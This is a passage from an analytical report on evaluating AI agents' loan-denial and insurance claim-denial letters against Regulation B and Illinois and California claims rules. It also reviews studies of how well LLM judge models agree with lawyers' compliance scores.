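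The key factors disclosed with a credit score explain the score, not the denial. A letter might list "balances too high compared with credit limits" and "too many recent inquiries" as key factors and give no other reasons. A judge could easily pass this letter because it looks specific. But the comments to Regulation B treat the two disclosures as separate, so a lender that gives only the key factors hasn't met the requirement to state its reasons for the denial. For that item, the rubric should instruct the judge to check the statement of reasons and ignore the score factors.

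The reverse mistake is to require FCRA wording in every notice. If the bank refused the woman based only on her application and its own records, it doesn't have to give her a disclosure about a credit report. The judge can't tell from the letter whether the bank consulted a report and failed to mention it, so the judge needs the file or a log of the agent's queries.

### A ratio of 52.3 percent

Srinivasan gives two examples of bad explanations for a loan denial. An agent that describes a debt-to-income ratio of 52.3 percent as "elevated" fails on factual precision, and a notice that cites "credit factors" fails on compliance. Applying both explanations to the same applicant shows how the two measures differ.

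Suppose the woman pays $2,615 a month on her debts and earns $5,000 a month before tax. Her debt-to-income ratio is 2,615 ÷ 5,000, or 52.3 percent, and the bank refuses her because of it. The table scores four ways of stating that reason, assuming that the rest of the notice is in order and that the figure appears nowhere else in the agent's output.

| Reason in the notice | Specific enough for Regulation B? | Factual precision for the ratio |
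|---|---|---|
| "Credit factors" | No | 0 |
| "Debt-to-income ratio" | Yes | 0 |
| "Excessive obligations in relation to income" | Yes | 0 |
| "Debt-to-income ratio of 52.3%" | Yes | 1 |

"Credit factors" fails the regulation's general requirement of specificity because it doesn't tell the applicant whether the problem was her debts, a missed payment or a short credit history. A judge that looked only for the two explanations the regulation expressly rejects would pass it, because it is neither of them.

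"Excessive obligations in relation to income" passes even though it gives no number, and the CFPB prints it on its own sample form. Congress had something similar in mind when it created the requirement. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which gives "their already over-extended financial situation", also without a number, as an example of a reason that applicants would benefit from knowing.

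Under comment 9(b)(2)-3, a lender may give "Debt-to-income ratio" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender may likewise write "length of residence", even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. By the same logic, "elevated debt-to-income ratio", which Srinivasan gives as an example of imprecision, would satisfy Regulation B.

The version with the figure also passes, and it's the most useful of the four. If the bank has counted her student loan twice, she is more likely to notice from "52.3%" than from a phrase about excessive obligations. But the figure itself may be wrong. If the agent miscalculated the ratio and denied her because of it, the notice accurately describes what the bank considered, and the mistake is in the decision. If the agent calculated 52.3% but typed 32.5%, the decision may be sound, but the notice misstates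 its basis. A judge would need the file to detect either mistake.

The three passes also depend on the ratio being the real reason. Suppose she earns another $1,800 a month from freelance work, which the agent left out because it couldn't verify the income. With that income, her ratio would be 2,615 ÷ 6,800, or 38.5 percent, and the bank would have lent her the money. The unverified income then looks like a principal reason, which the bank had to disclose. But the letter cites only "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and doesn't mention the freelance work, the one thing she could do something about.

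### Rubrics stricter or looser than the law

For loan denials, Srinivasan's judge had to decide whether the output met Regulation B's standard, which the paper summarizes as "specific and accurate reasons". In arguing that compliance deserves a separate axis, Srinivasan also lists the "enumeration of factors considered and rejected" among the demands of regulatory standards. But Section 1002.9 requires the principal reasons for the refusal, not the factors that the lender considered and dismissed. In a diagram, Srinivasan also faults a notice for omitting "cited ECOA factors", but the statute has no list of credit factors to cite, so each lender reports its own.

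A notice written to satisfy the stricter description could be worse for the applicant. Suppose the woman also had a gap in her employment, which the bank accepted as medical leave. If the rubric rewards listing factors the agent considered and rejected, the agent will mention the gap. She may well conclude that it hurt her application and try to fix the wrong problem. The list of factors belongs in the memo to the bank's file, where a reviewer can use it to see how the agent handled conflicting evidence.

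Even the paper's short summary of the standard is stricter than the rule in one respect. A lender may lawfully send a notice without reasons if it explains how to get them, but a judge told that the notice must contain specific reasons would fail it. The judge might also fail "Your debt-to-income ratio exceeds the limit in our lending policy" because it mentions a policy. Under the regulation, citing a policy is not enough on its own, but this sentence also names the factor, the debt-to-income ratio.

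A bank may have good reason to include the figure in every letter even though the law doesn't require it, because it prevents complaints or because customers deserve a real explanation. But if that item counts toward a compliance score, a bank that sent no unlawful notices could score 0.70, the same as a bank that broke the rule in three letters out of ten. Reporting separate scores for the legal minimum and the bank's own standard avoids this.

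Rubrics can also be too lenient. The judge in LongHorizon-Bench read the agent's decision, memo and notice together. If the memo gives the ratio as 52.3 percent but the notice cites "credit factors", a judge might pass the output because the memo contains a specific reason. The applicant receives only the notice, so the judge should read it by itself when scoring items that depend only on the notice.

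A rubric that covers only the reasons for denial will also miss a letter that states them very well but omits the ECOA notice and the name of the federal agency. That letter violates section 1002.9, and the omission is easy to detect. Banks that use a fixed template will rarely make this mistake, but an agent that writes each letter from scratch can make it on any application.

### Denials that do not look like denials

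An evaluation that scores compliance only when the agent's decision is "deny" will miss several situations in which the lender owes a notice.

The most common case is probably the counteroffer. The applicant asks for $30,000 and the bank offers $20,000. The bank has 30 days after receiving the completed application to notify her of the counteroffer. If she accepts or uses the credit, the bank doesn't have to send an adverse action notice. If she does neither, it must send one within 90 days of the counteroffer, though it doesn't have to keep the offer open that long. The bank can avoid a second letter by sending a combined counteroffer and adverse action notice at the start, for which the CFPB provides sample form C-4. If it sends only a counteroffer, the test would have to include the applicant's response, because that determines whether an adverse action notice is required later.

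A lender has two options when an application is incomplete. It can send the applicant a written request that specifies the missing information, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that it will otherwise stop considering the application. If she misses the deadline, the lender has no further obligations under this section of Regulation B. Alternatively, it can deny the application and give incompleteness as the reason, but only if it lacks enough information to decide. If the lender could already tell from her pay slips and debts that she didn't qualify, it must give those reasons instead. The same denial letter could therefore be lawful for one applicant and unlawful for another, so a reviewer needs the applicant's file to judge it.

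Existing customers can suffer adverse action without having applied for anything. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) includes closing an account and making its terms worse among its examples, as well as refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender has 30 days to send a notice with reasons. A change in terms isn't adverse action, however, if it affects all or substantially all of a class of the lender's accounts. A bank that cuts one customer's card limit from $8,000 to $3,000 should send her a notice, but it doesn't have to if it makes the same cut for every holder of that card. To tell which happened, the evaluator needs data about other people's accounts, which won't be in the customer's file.

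An informal inquiry can also become a denial. Suppose a visitor to a bank's website asks an AI agent whether she could get a mortgage. If the agent explains the bank's loan programs and tells her what she could qualify for, the bank may treat the exchange as an inquiry. If the agent evaluates her information and tells her the bank wouldn't approve her because of a past bankruptcy, the bank has denied an application under the comments and must send a notice. A chat agent could easily do this without anyone at the bank realizing it had made a credit decision. Compliance tests should include such conversations, since a review of the notices a bank sent would miss the ones it failed to send.

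When a loan marketplace sends one application to several lenders and the applicant accepts an offer from one of them, the others needn't notify her. If she accepts none, every lender that refused her must give notice, directly or through the marketplace. A combined letter must name each lender and, if it states reasons, make clear which reasons came from which lender. A judge that found three specific reasons in such a letter would still have to check that each was attributed to a lender.

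### What the lender owes when it says yes

Regulation B requires lenders to notify applicants of an approval within 30 days, the same deadline as for a refusal. This duty applied even to the approved mortgage that Srinivasan scored as "trivially compliant." Notification can be implied, so handing over the credit card or the money is enough.

A judge can't tell from the agent's output whether the bank notified the applicant on time, because the output is only a recommendation to approve. An agent that recommended approval on day 12 would get full marks even if the approval sat in a queue until day 45. A narrow exception applies when the bank and the applicant both expect the applicant to ask about the outcome. If the bank approves such an application and the applicant hasn't inquired within 30 days of applying, the bank may treat the application as withdrawn.

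An evaluator could score approvals on whether the creditor met the notice deadline and report the results separately from those for denials. An approval for less than the applicant requested belongs with counteroffers.

### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, and both are still often cited. Circular 2022-03 covers models so complex that a lender can't identify the reasons for its own decisions. The CFPB concluded, as it did in the note on its archived machine-learning post, that a lender may not use such a model, and added that a lender's failure to understand its own system is no defense. In a footnote, it warns that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so the lender has to validate the approximation.

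In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB wrote that a lender using the sample form's checklist can't tick the nearest reason when the real one isn't listed. The lender has to change the form or write the real reason under "other". If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender believes that her profession predicts her income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is likely too vague, and the notice may have to give the type of business or the goods she bought.

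Both circulars are on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, as is a 2022 advisory opinion on worse terms for existing accounts. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB decided not to enforce the documents while it reviewed them and said the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB didn't dispute the content or conclusions of any of them in its withdrawal notice.

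The circulars were policy statements that, by their own terms, imposed no legal requirements on lenders, so their withdrawal removed none. Their argument consists mostly of quotations from the statute, the regulation and the official comments, all of which remain in force. Comment 9(b)(2)-2 requires lenders to describe accurately the factors they actually considered. Comment 9(b)(2)-4 requires a lender that uses a scoring system to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. A comment on the sample forms in Appendix C bars lenders from ticking the closest listed reason instead of giving the actual one.

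Lenders and evaluators have lost the CFPB's official view of particular cases. "Insufficient projected income" for a refusal based on profession still looks inaccurate under the comments, but a lender could now argue that the phrase describes the same factor in broader terms. The comments on the sample forms offer some help, because under them a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's broader "insufficient credit references". By that standard, "insufficient projected income" is too broad a reason for a refusal based on profession.

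A rubric should therefore cite the regulation and the comments for each item and use the circulars' examples only as test cases. If a judge fails a notice "under Circular 2023-03", a lender can reply that the circular no longer exists, but the same verdict under comment 9(b)(2)-2 is much harder to dismiss.

### The 2026 amendments

The rule that removed the effects test in 2026 did not change section 1002.9, its comments or the sample forms. Its amending instructions revise parts of four other sections, on discouragement, the use of information, special credit programs and lenders' tests of their own compliance, along with the comments on some of these sections and on scoring systems. The CFPB also determined that the rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026, reaches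 the same conclusion about the notice.

The CFPB issued a second final rule on Regulation B in 2026, which narrows an earlier rule on the data that lenders must collect about small-business lending (KPMG, 2026). It doesn't concern the notice. The lawsuit that Rouzer announced in October doesn't either, so the rubric for the letter will stay the same even if the plaintiffs win.

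## Scoring a claim denial against state insurance rules

A denied insurance claim falls under the rules of a particular state, unlike a denied loan, which falls under Regulation B's single national standard. The same claim denial letter can therefore comply with one state's rules and violate another's.

### The model act and the model regulation

Many state rules are based on two NAIC models. The NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), known as model 900, lists improper claims practices, including failure to give a prompt, reasonable and accurate explanation of a denial. The act treats a listed practice as improper only if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the act, or so often that it amounts to a general business practice. One bad explanation would therefore rarely violate the act, but a high rate of them across a few hundred denials could. The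 act gives policyholders no right to sue, and the NAIC says in a drafting note that the act is "inherently inconsistent" with private lawsuits.

The companion regulation for property and casualty claims, model 902, is more specific. An insurer has 21 days after receiving proof of loss to accept or deny the claim, although it can give notice that it needs more time. A denial must be in writing and refer to any policy provision, condition or exclusion the insurer relies on. The insurer must also keep a file detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct how it handled the claim.

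States have adopted the models unevenly. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) listed ten states, including New York and Ohio, that had not adopted the act's clause on explaining denials, and reported that Georgia required an explanation only if the claimant asked for one in writing. The list is old, and a state without the clause may impose the same duty by regulation, so an evaluator has to check the state's current statute and its regulations.

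### Illinois and California compared

Illinois's rule is section 919.50 of its insurance regulations, the Illinois Department of Insurance's *Required Practices for all Insurance Companies*. California's is section 2695.7(b), which the California Department of Insurance's *Guide for Adjusting Property Claims in California After a Major Disaster* (2020) reproduces for adjusters. The table compares what each state requires when an insurer denies its own policyholder's claim.

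| Subject | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Policy provision | Clearly set forth the definition, limitation, exclusion or condition | Refer to the provision, condition or exclusion |
| Application to the facts | Give a reasonable explanation of the basis for the denial | Explain how the provision applies to the claim |
| Grounds | No express duty to list them all | List every basis, with the factual and legal support the insurer knows of |
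| Where to complain | Include a notice with the department's Chicago and Springfield addresses | State the right to a review by the department, with the reviewing unit's address and telephone number |
| Deadline | 30 days after completing the investigation and determining liability | 40 days after receiving proof of claim, unless the insurer extends the time in writing |

Illinois and California differ on how a denial letter must cite the policy. Illinois requires a letter that "clearly sets forth" the exclusion. It is doubtful that "Denied under Exclusion 9" does this, because the homeowner would have to find her policy to learn what Exclusion 9 excludes. An insurer there would be wise to quote the exclusion or at least describe it. In California the reference is enough, but the insurer must also explain how the exclusion applies to the loss, so a letter that quotes the whole exclusion and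 adds only that it "applies" fails.

California requires insurers to list every basis for denying a claim, but compliance is hard to check from the denial letter alone. If the insurer relies on both an exclusion and late notice of the loss, it has to list both. A judge can see the grounds in the letter but can't tell whether the adjuster's notes contain another. The insurer also need not disclose information that could alert a claimant to a fraud investigation, so a letter may lawfully omit a ground without explaining why.

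The deadlines run from different events. California's starts with proof of claim, which doesn't have to be a form. Property Insurance Coverage Law explains that it can be any evidence of the claim that reasonably supports the amount, whether the policyholder sent it or the insurer found it. Suppose an insurer receives a repair estimate that meets this definition on February 10, 2026. It finishes its investigation and decides to deny the claim on March 10, then mails the letter on April 2. Illinois's 30 days run from March 10 to April 9, so the letter is on time, provided the insurer also decided within a "reasonable time", which the section doesn't define in days. California's 40 days ended on March 22, so the letter is late there unless the insurer had already written to say what further information it needed and why it couldn't yet decide.

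In California, an insurer that takes extra time to decide a claim must send an update every 30 days. Donovan, interviewed for Claims Journal's *Improper Documentation a Frequent Reason for Claims Handling Citations* (2020), said that insurers sometimes send delay notices without an explanation. An evaluation that collects only denial letters would miss that fault.

### Partial payments and other people's claims

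Both states require an explanation when the insurer pays only part of a claim. The compliance measure in LongHorizon-Bench covers denials, so read strictly, it excludes partial-payment letters. But Srinivasan's argument for the measure begins with one, in which an agent correctly pays $8,500 of a claim and writes that the claim is partially covered "because the policy provisions apply". Srinivasan scores this letter 0 on compliance because it doesn't quote the coverage provision, doesn't mention a wear-and-tear exclusion that the adjuster considered and rejected, and paraphrases the repair estimate instead of showing how the agent reached $8,500.

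The letter should fail in both states because "the policy provisions apply" explains nothing. The second fault is a poor reason to fail it, since the two states' rules on letters, like Regulation B, don't require the company to list grounds it considered and rejected. The third fault has some basis in California law. A California insurer that settles a loss on a written estimate must give the claimant a copy of the estimate and fully explain in writing any deduction for depreciation. A rubric for partial payments in California therefore needs items that a rubric for full denials doesn't.

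The rules also change when the claimant isn't the policyholder. Suppose a driver claims against the insurer of the person who hit her car. If the insurer denies the claim in Illinois, it must give her a reasonable written explanation, but section 919.50 requires the complaint notice only in letters to policyholders. California's rule, as worded, requires the insurer to deny her claim in writing and tell her about the department's review, but it requires an explanation only for policyholders' claims. A judge that applied the table above to her letter could fail a lawful denial in either state.

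### What the claim file has to show

Illinois's claim-file duty resembles California's. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Examinations* requires the file to contain detailed documentation "to permit reconstruction of the company's activities". The department's *Definitions/Explanations* defines documentation as all pertinent communications, transactions, notes and work papers, properly dated. California is stricter about dates. The California Code of Regulations' *File and Record Documentation* requires the insurer to record when it received, processed and sent every material document in the file, and to keep its files for the current year and the previous four.

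A letter can't show that the insurer met this duty, because the duty concerns everything the letter leaves out. Suppose a letter dated March 20 relies on an engineer's report. The file would show whether the report arrived before that date or five days after it, and whether a second engineer had disagreed, but the letter would read the same in every case.

In both states, for example, an insurer may not deny a claim based on information from a telephone conversation or personal interview unless it has documented the conversation in the claim file. Suppose an AI voice agent calls the homeowner, who mentions that the cracks are several years old, and a second agent cites this in the denial letter. If the first agent saved no record of the call, the denial is unlawful even if the letter reports the conversation accurately.

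Neither state's file rule exempts work done by software. An insurer that uses an agent should assume that the agent's drafts, the policy passages it retrieved and its database search results count as notes or work papers, and keep them with their dates. Human adjusters already have trouble with this duty. Donovan told Claims Journal that better documentation could have resolved most of regulators' criticisms of claims handling. An agent that logs every step could document claims better than people do, if the insurer keeps the log.

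Policyholders in California can check some of this. Insurers handling property claims there must tell claimants that they can request copies of claim-related documents, and must supply the copies within 15 calendar days of a request. The California Department of Insurance (2025) reminded insurers of both duties after wildfire survivors complained that they couldn't get their documents. A homeowner whose denial letter describes a slow leak can ask for the plumber's report and check whether it does too.

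### The Chicago foundation claim, item by item

In LongHorizon-Bench, the denial of the Chicago foundation claim scored 1.00 on compliance because it named Exclusion 9. The house is in Illinois, so the Illinois rule is the natural one to apply. The California column below shows how the same output would fare if the house and its owner were in California.

Srinivasan published only the scores, short notes on them, and the 220-character preview, which comes from the rationale memo, not the letter to the homeowner. The preview gives the address, the policy number, the date of loss (February 6, 2026) and the date of an engineer's report (February 15). According to the notes, the denial notice cites Exclusion 9.

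| Item | Illinois | California | What the published material shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial in writing | Pass | Pass | The output included a denial notice |
| Policy provision | Cannot tell | Pass | The notice cites Exclusion 9, but its wording is unpublished |
| Application to the facts | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | The memo cites an engineer's report; the notice may or may not |
| All grounds listed | Not required | Cannot tell | Neither the full notice nor the agent's other findings |
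| Where to complain | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Nothing |
| Deadline | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No date of mailing, decision or proof of claim |

The perfect score becomes one pass out of five items under the Illinois rule and two out of six under California's. The other items are unknown rather than failed, because the letter is missing and may have met the requirements.

Srinivasan describes the notice as citing Exclusion 9 "with the policy-provision anchor", which could mean that the notice quotes the exclusion or only that it ties the number to the policy. If the notice quotes the exclusion, the Illinois entry would change to a pass.

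Some indirect evidence suggests that the agent applied the exclusion to the facts. The judge for reasoning coherence found that the output attributed the cracking to long-term settlement rather than a sudden event, as the reference answer required, so the agent probably explained the link between the engineer's report and the exclusion somewhere. But the judge read both the memo and the notice, and if the explanation is only in the memo, the notice fails in California.

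If the full notice were published, readers could check the policy provision, the application and the complaint information. They would also need the case file to check the list of grounds. They could not tell whether the deadline was met, because the case is synthetic and nobody mailed the letter.

### Why one generic prompt is unsafe

For claim denials, Srinivasan's judge had to decide whether the output met the applicable state regulation, which the paper summarizes as requiring "reference to the coverage provisions actually applied". This summary is close to the wording of model 902, but it omits the complaint notice that Illinois and California require and the explanation that California requires of how the provision applies.

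In one letter about the ruined kitchen floor, the insurer quotes the slow-leak exclusion in full and reports that the plumber found months of seepage. The letter ends with a complaint notice in the Illinois form, which has postal addresses but no telephone number. It can pass in Illinois if the addresses are right. The same format fails in California, even with the California department's address, because the rule there requires a telephone number and a statement that the homeowner may have the denial reviewed.

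In the second letter, the insurer cites the exclusion only by its number. It explains which of the plumber's findings bring the leak under that exclusion, states that it has no other ground for the denial, and includes the California department's review statement with the address and telephone number. This letter passes in California. In Illinois, even with the correct local notice, a strict examiner could fail it because it never sets out what the exclusion covers. A judge with a single "state standard" would give each letter the same verdict in both states, and so would be wrong about each letter in at least one state.

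An instruction to apply the relevant state's law helps only if the judge can identify that state, and the property's address isn't always enough. The Illinois Department of Insurance's definitions limit "policy" to contracts issued to Illinois residents, while its section on examinations refers to policies on Illinois risks. If the owner of the Chicago house lives in California and rents it out, a lawyer has to decide which rules govern the letter, and the insurer should give the judge that answer as a fact.

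The judge also needs the current text of the rules. Illinois last amended the section containing its complaint notice in January 2025, so a model relying on its training data might approve outdated wording. The rules also vary by type of insurance. California's 40-day limit doesn't apply to mortgage guaranty insurance, some disability policies, or repair bills under collision and comprehensive car insurance, but its rules on the content of denials still apply. For benefits from an employer's plan, the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act can displace state law, and the plan's notice may follow a different list of contents. Boston University's *Notice of Claim Decision*, for example, lists the specific plan provisions, any further information needed, and the review procedure.

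If a language model draws up the rubric for each state, it may miss some legal requirements. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) tested a related task in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. They had models generate 1,800 test scenarios for AI agents in fintech, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, and counted how many of 125 requirements from primary legal sources the scenarios covered. Scenarios built from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules, covered 48.3 percent, compared with 33.1 percent for those built by crossing types of user with types of situation.

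Tuan and Sanyal gave the ontology method only 70 percent of its material to keep the test from being circular, so its 48.3 percent result probably understates what it could do. Its lead over simply prompting a model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the method still missed about half the requirements. For a letter governed by five or six provisions, a lawyer can write the items from the regulation in an afternoon, and the judge model can then apply them to thousands of letters.

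### New rules on AI in claim denials

Several states have restricted the use of AI in health insurance denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. Texas's SB 815 took effect in September 2025 and applies to utilization review agents, which decide whether treatment is necessary. They may not use an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. Under Arizona's HB 2175, effective in July 2026, a medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

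A judge can check little of what these laws add by reading the letter, because the requirements depend on who made the decision. A physician's signature looks the same whether she studied the patient's records or clicked "approve" on an agent's draft. The insurer's records need to show who reviewed the case, that person's qualifications, what the agent recommended, and which records the reviewer opened and when. If the log shows a physician's approvals two seconds apart, an examiner has reason to doubt that any review took place.

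None of the three laws would apply to the foundation claim, which concerns property insurance. The ordinary claims rules apply whether a person or an agent wrote the denial. The NAIC made the same point about insurance law generally in a December 2023 model bulletin, which Illinois adopted in 2024. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written program for governing their AI systems that covers testing, human oversight and outside vendors, and regulators may ask for the records behind it.

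The NAIC has since drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool for examiners, which a dozen states began piloting in 2026. Its questionnaires cover how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what, how it governs them, how its high-risk systems work, and what data goes into them. To answer them for a claims agent, an insurer would need its model inventory, test results and data records, none of which appear in a denial letter.

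## AIReg-Bench: a judge model's compliance scores compared with lawyers' scores

LongHorizon-Bench has no lawyers' labels, so nobody knows how often its judge passes a letter that breaks the rule. The closest evidence comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which covers a different law, the European Union's AI Act. Legally trained people and ten language models scored the same documents for compliance with the Act. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to assess the system's compliance before putting it on the EU market.

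### 120 documents, three readers each

An assessor relies mainly on the provider's technical documentation, which companies rarely publish. Marino and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 120 fictional excerpts. The model first invented AI systems for eight uses, including credit scoring and hiring. It then wrote profiles of how each system would comply with or break one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote an excerpt to fit each profile without stating any violation. The researchers meant a third of the excerpts to show compliance and the rest to show a violation.

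One excerpt describes a traffic-safety system trained mostly on data from affluent city centers. Outlying areas had about 35 percent of the roads but supplied less than 12 percent of the system's incident reports. The provider had only partly corrected the resulting bias. Whether this violates the article on data is a matter of judgment.

The six annotators were two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student. Three of them read each excerpt and scored its probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They gave the traffic system 2, 3 and 3. The median score served as the reference.

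The annotators agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one strict and one generous, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. The widest split was over a credit-scoring system's compliance with the article on risk management, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The reference score is the median, 5, so a model that also scored it 1 would be four points off.

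### Agreement and leniency

Marino and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the human median using weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large gaps more than small ones. The table shows five of the ten models, including the best and the worst.

| Model | Kappa with human median | Rank correlation | Scored above median | Scored below median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
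| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. Its 0.863 doesn't show that it beat the lawyers, whose figure was 0.651, because the annotators were compared with one another while the model was compared with the median, a steadier target. A fairer test is whether a model's scores are close enough to the other annotators' for it to replace a given person. On 60 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified as a substitute for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier and have stronger successors, so the spread between them is more informative than the ranking.

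For anyone scoring denial letters, the most worrying result is that some models are lenient. When o3 mini disagreed with the median, it nearly always gave the higher score. GPT-4o had the second-best rank correlation of the ten models, so it put the documents in roughly the right order, but it scored too many of them too high. Nagl (2026) points out in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* that correlation can be perfect even when every grade is three points too high. An error like that can turn a fail into a pass without changing the ranking.

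Marino and colleagues also tried instructing GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair". This reduced its average overstatement from 0.458 to 0.125 points, but kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and the average error grew. The model lowered its scores without getting better at identifying which documents deserved lower scores. Withholding the text of the relevant article lowered kappa more, to 0.654.

### What carries over to denial letters

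The last result applies directly to Regulation B and the claims rules, so a company should give its judge model the text of the provision. The judge may also be lenient, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly strict, so the company should check for leniency before publishing a score.

The lawyers' level of agreement is harder to apply to Regulation B. They were interpreting a new law that no court had interpreted, and one of them noted that its article on data has few clear-cut rules. Regulation B has had official comments for decades, so lawyers would probably agree more often that "You did not meet our internal standards" does not comply than the annotators agreed about the traffic system. They might still disagree about whether "insufficient projected income" is specific enough.

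AIReg-Bench also leaves out the faults that matter most in a denial notice. Marino and colleagues told the model that wrote the excerpts not to create violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation, so each intended violation was a feature of the AI system that the excerpt could describe. A denial notice can break Regulation B by giving a false reason or omitting a principal one, and a high score on the benchmark is no evidence that a judge model would catch either fault.

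### The Polish appeal chamber exam

Judge models can do much worse than o3 mini. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its members must pass an exam that includes writing a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the 2025 exam. The official committee graded the models' judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

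| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee on legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o on legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o scored the judgments too generously and too similarly. Its best and worst scores were five points apart, compared with 29 for the committee. The committee found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist, and that Bielik, a smaller Polish model, had repeated provisions from the exam question without interpreting them. GPT-4o gave both 28 out of 30 for their use of the law. The two graders' scores for language and style were much closer, and the committee admitted that some of the texts had at first looked convincing to it too.

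Three judgments from one judge model, which is already dated, are weak evidence for a general failure rate. But a claim denial can go wrong in the same way. A letter may sound like a confident insurer while citing an exclusion that doesn't apply to the loss. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes a milder version of this mistake, in which judge models were more lenient than lawyers because they mistook similar legal concepts for the same one. A judge that treats "wear and tear" and "settling of foundations" as interchangeable would pass a letter that cites the wrong exclusion.

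Karp and colleagues also gave models narrow questions about 101 appeals, such as whether the appellant had a representative and had notified the other side. GPT-4.1 answered the yes-or-no questions with 98.6 percent accuracy. It could easily find stated facts in a legal file, while another model of the same generation couldn't tell good legal reasoning from bad.

### Judges with an answer key

A judge model in insurance underwriting did far better. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants on tasks such as deciding whether a business qualifies for cover. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, only had to decide whether the assistant's final answer matched a reference answer worked out from a fictional insurer's rules. On 100 held-out samples, it agreed with a human annotator more than 95 percent of the time.

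The Polish judge also had a reference answer, so having one can't be the whole explanation. The difference lies in how each judge had to use its reference answer. An underwriting answer is a decision or a number, so the judge only has to check whether it matches. A legal judgment can reach the right result by bad reasoning, so a grader with the model solution must still work out whether each argument holds. Dsouza and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build a general judge for hallucinations (invented information). Most versions raised too many false alarms, for instance by labelling bad reasoning as invention. They settled for a narrow check that looked for insurance products that weren't in the guidelines.

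The labelers also had different tasks. The Polish committee assessed the law, while Dsouza and colleagues' single annotator compared the assistant's answer with the reference answer. The 95 percent therefore measures how well the judge can match answers. If a reference answer were wrong, the annotator and the judge would agree on the wrong verdict. With one annotator, it is also impossible to tell how often two people would have agreed.

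A judge that matches the annotator on 95 percent of answers can still pass a large share of the wrong ones. If 20 of the 100 answers were wrong, and the judge passed five of those but made no other mistakes, it would agree with the annotator on 95 answers while passing a quarter of the wrong ones.

For *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) wrote 110 questions about the EU AI Act that call for answers in prose, and gave the judge model up to five pass-or-fail criteria for each. In early tests, this worked better than having the judge compare each answer with a reference answer. A human reviewer later agreed with all 50 verdicts in a sample, about half of which came from failed or inconsistent cases. The judge had given different verdicts between runs in two of the 50, so agreement could have been 96 percent.

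A judge model can apply a criterion correctly even when the criterion itself is questionable. On one question, 45 of 48 verdicts were "fail" because the criterion required a clear "no" and the assistants had typically answered "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. A bank whose rubric required the exact debt ratio would have the same problem.

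### American legal text

The best evidence on United States law comes from *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which uses yes-or-no rubrics written by attorneys. Three attorneys and three judge models scored 341 rubric items from 45 answers to legal research questions. Individual attorneys matched the majority verdict on 83.4 percent of items, a kappa of 0.644. The judge models' kappas with the majority were between 0.708 and 0.726. Nagl cautions that the judge models' and attorneys' figures are not directly comparable, but these models were much closer to the attorneys' verdicts than the Polish one was.

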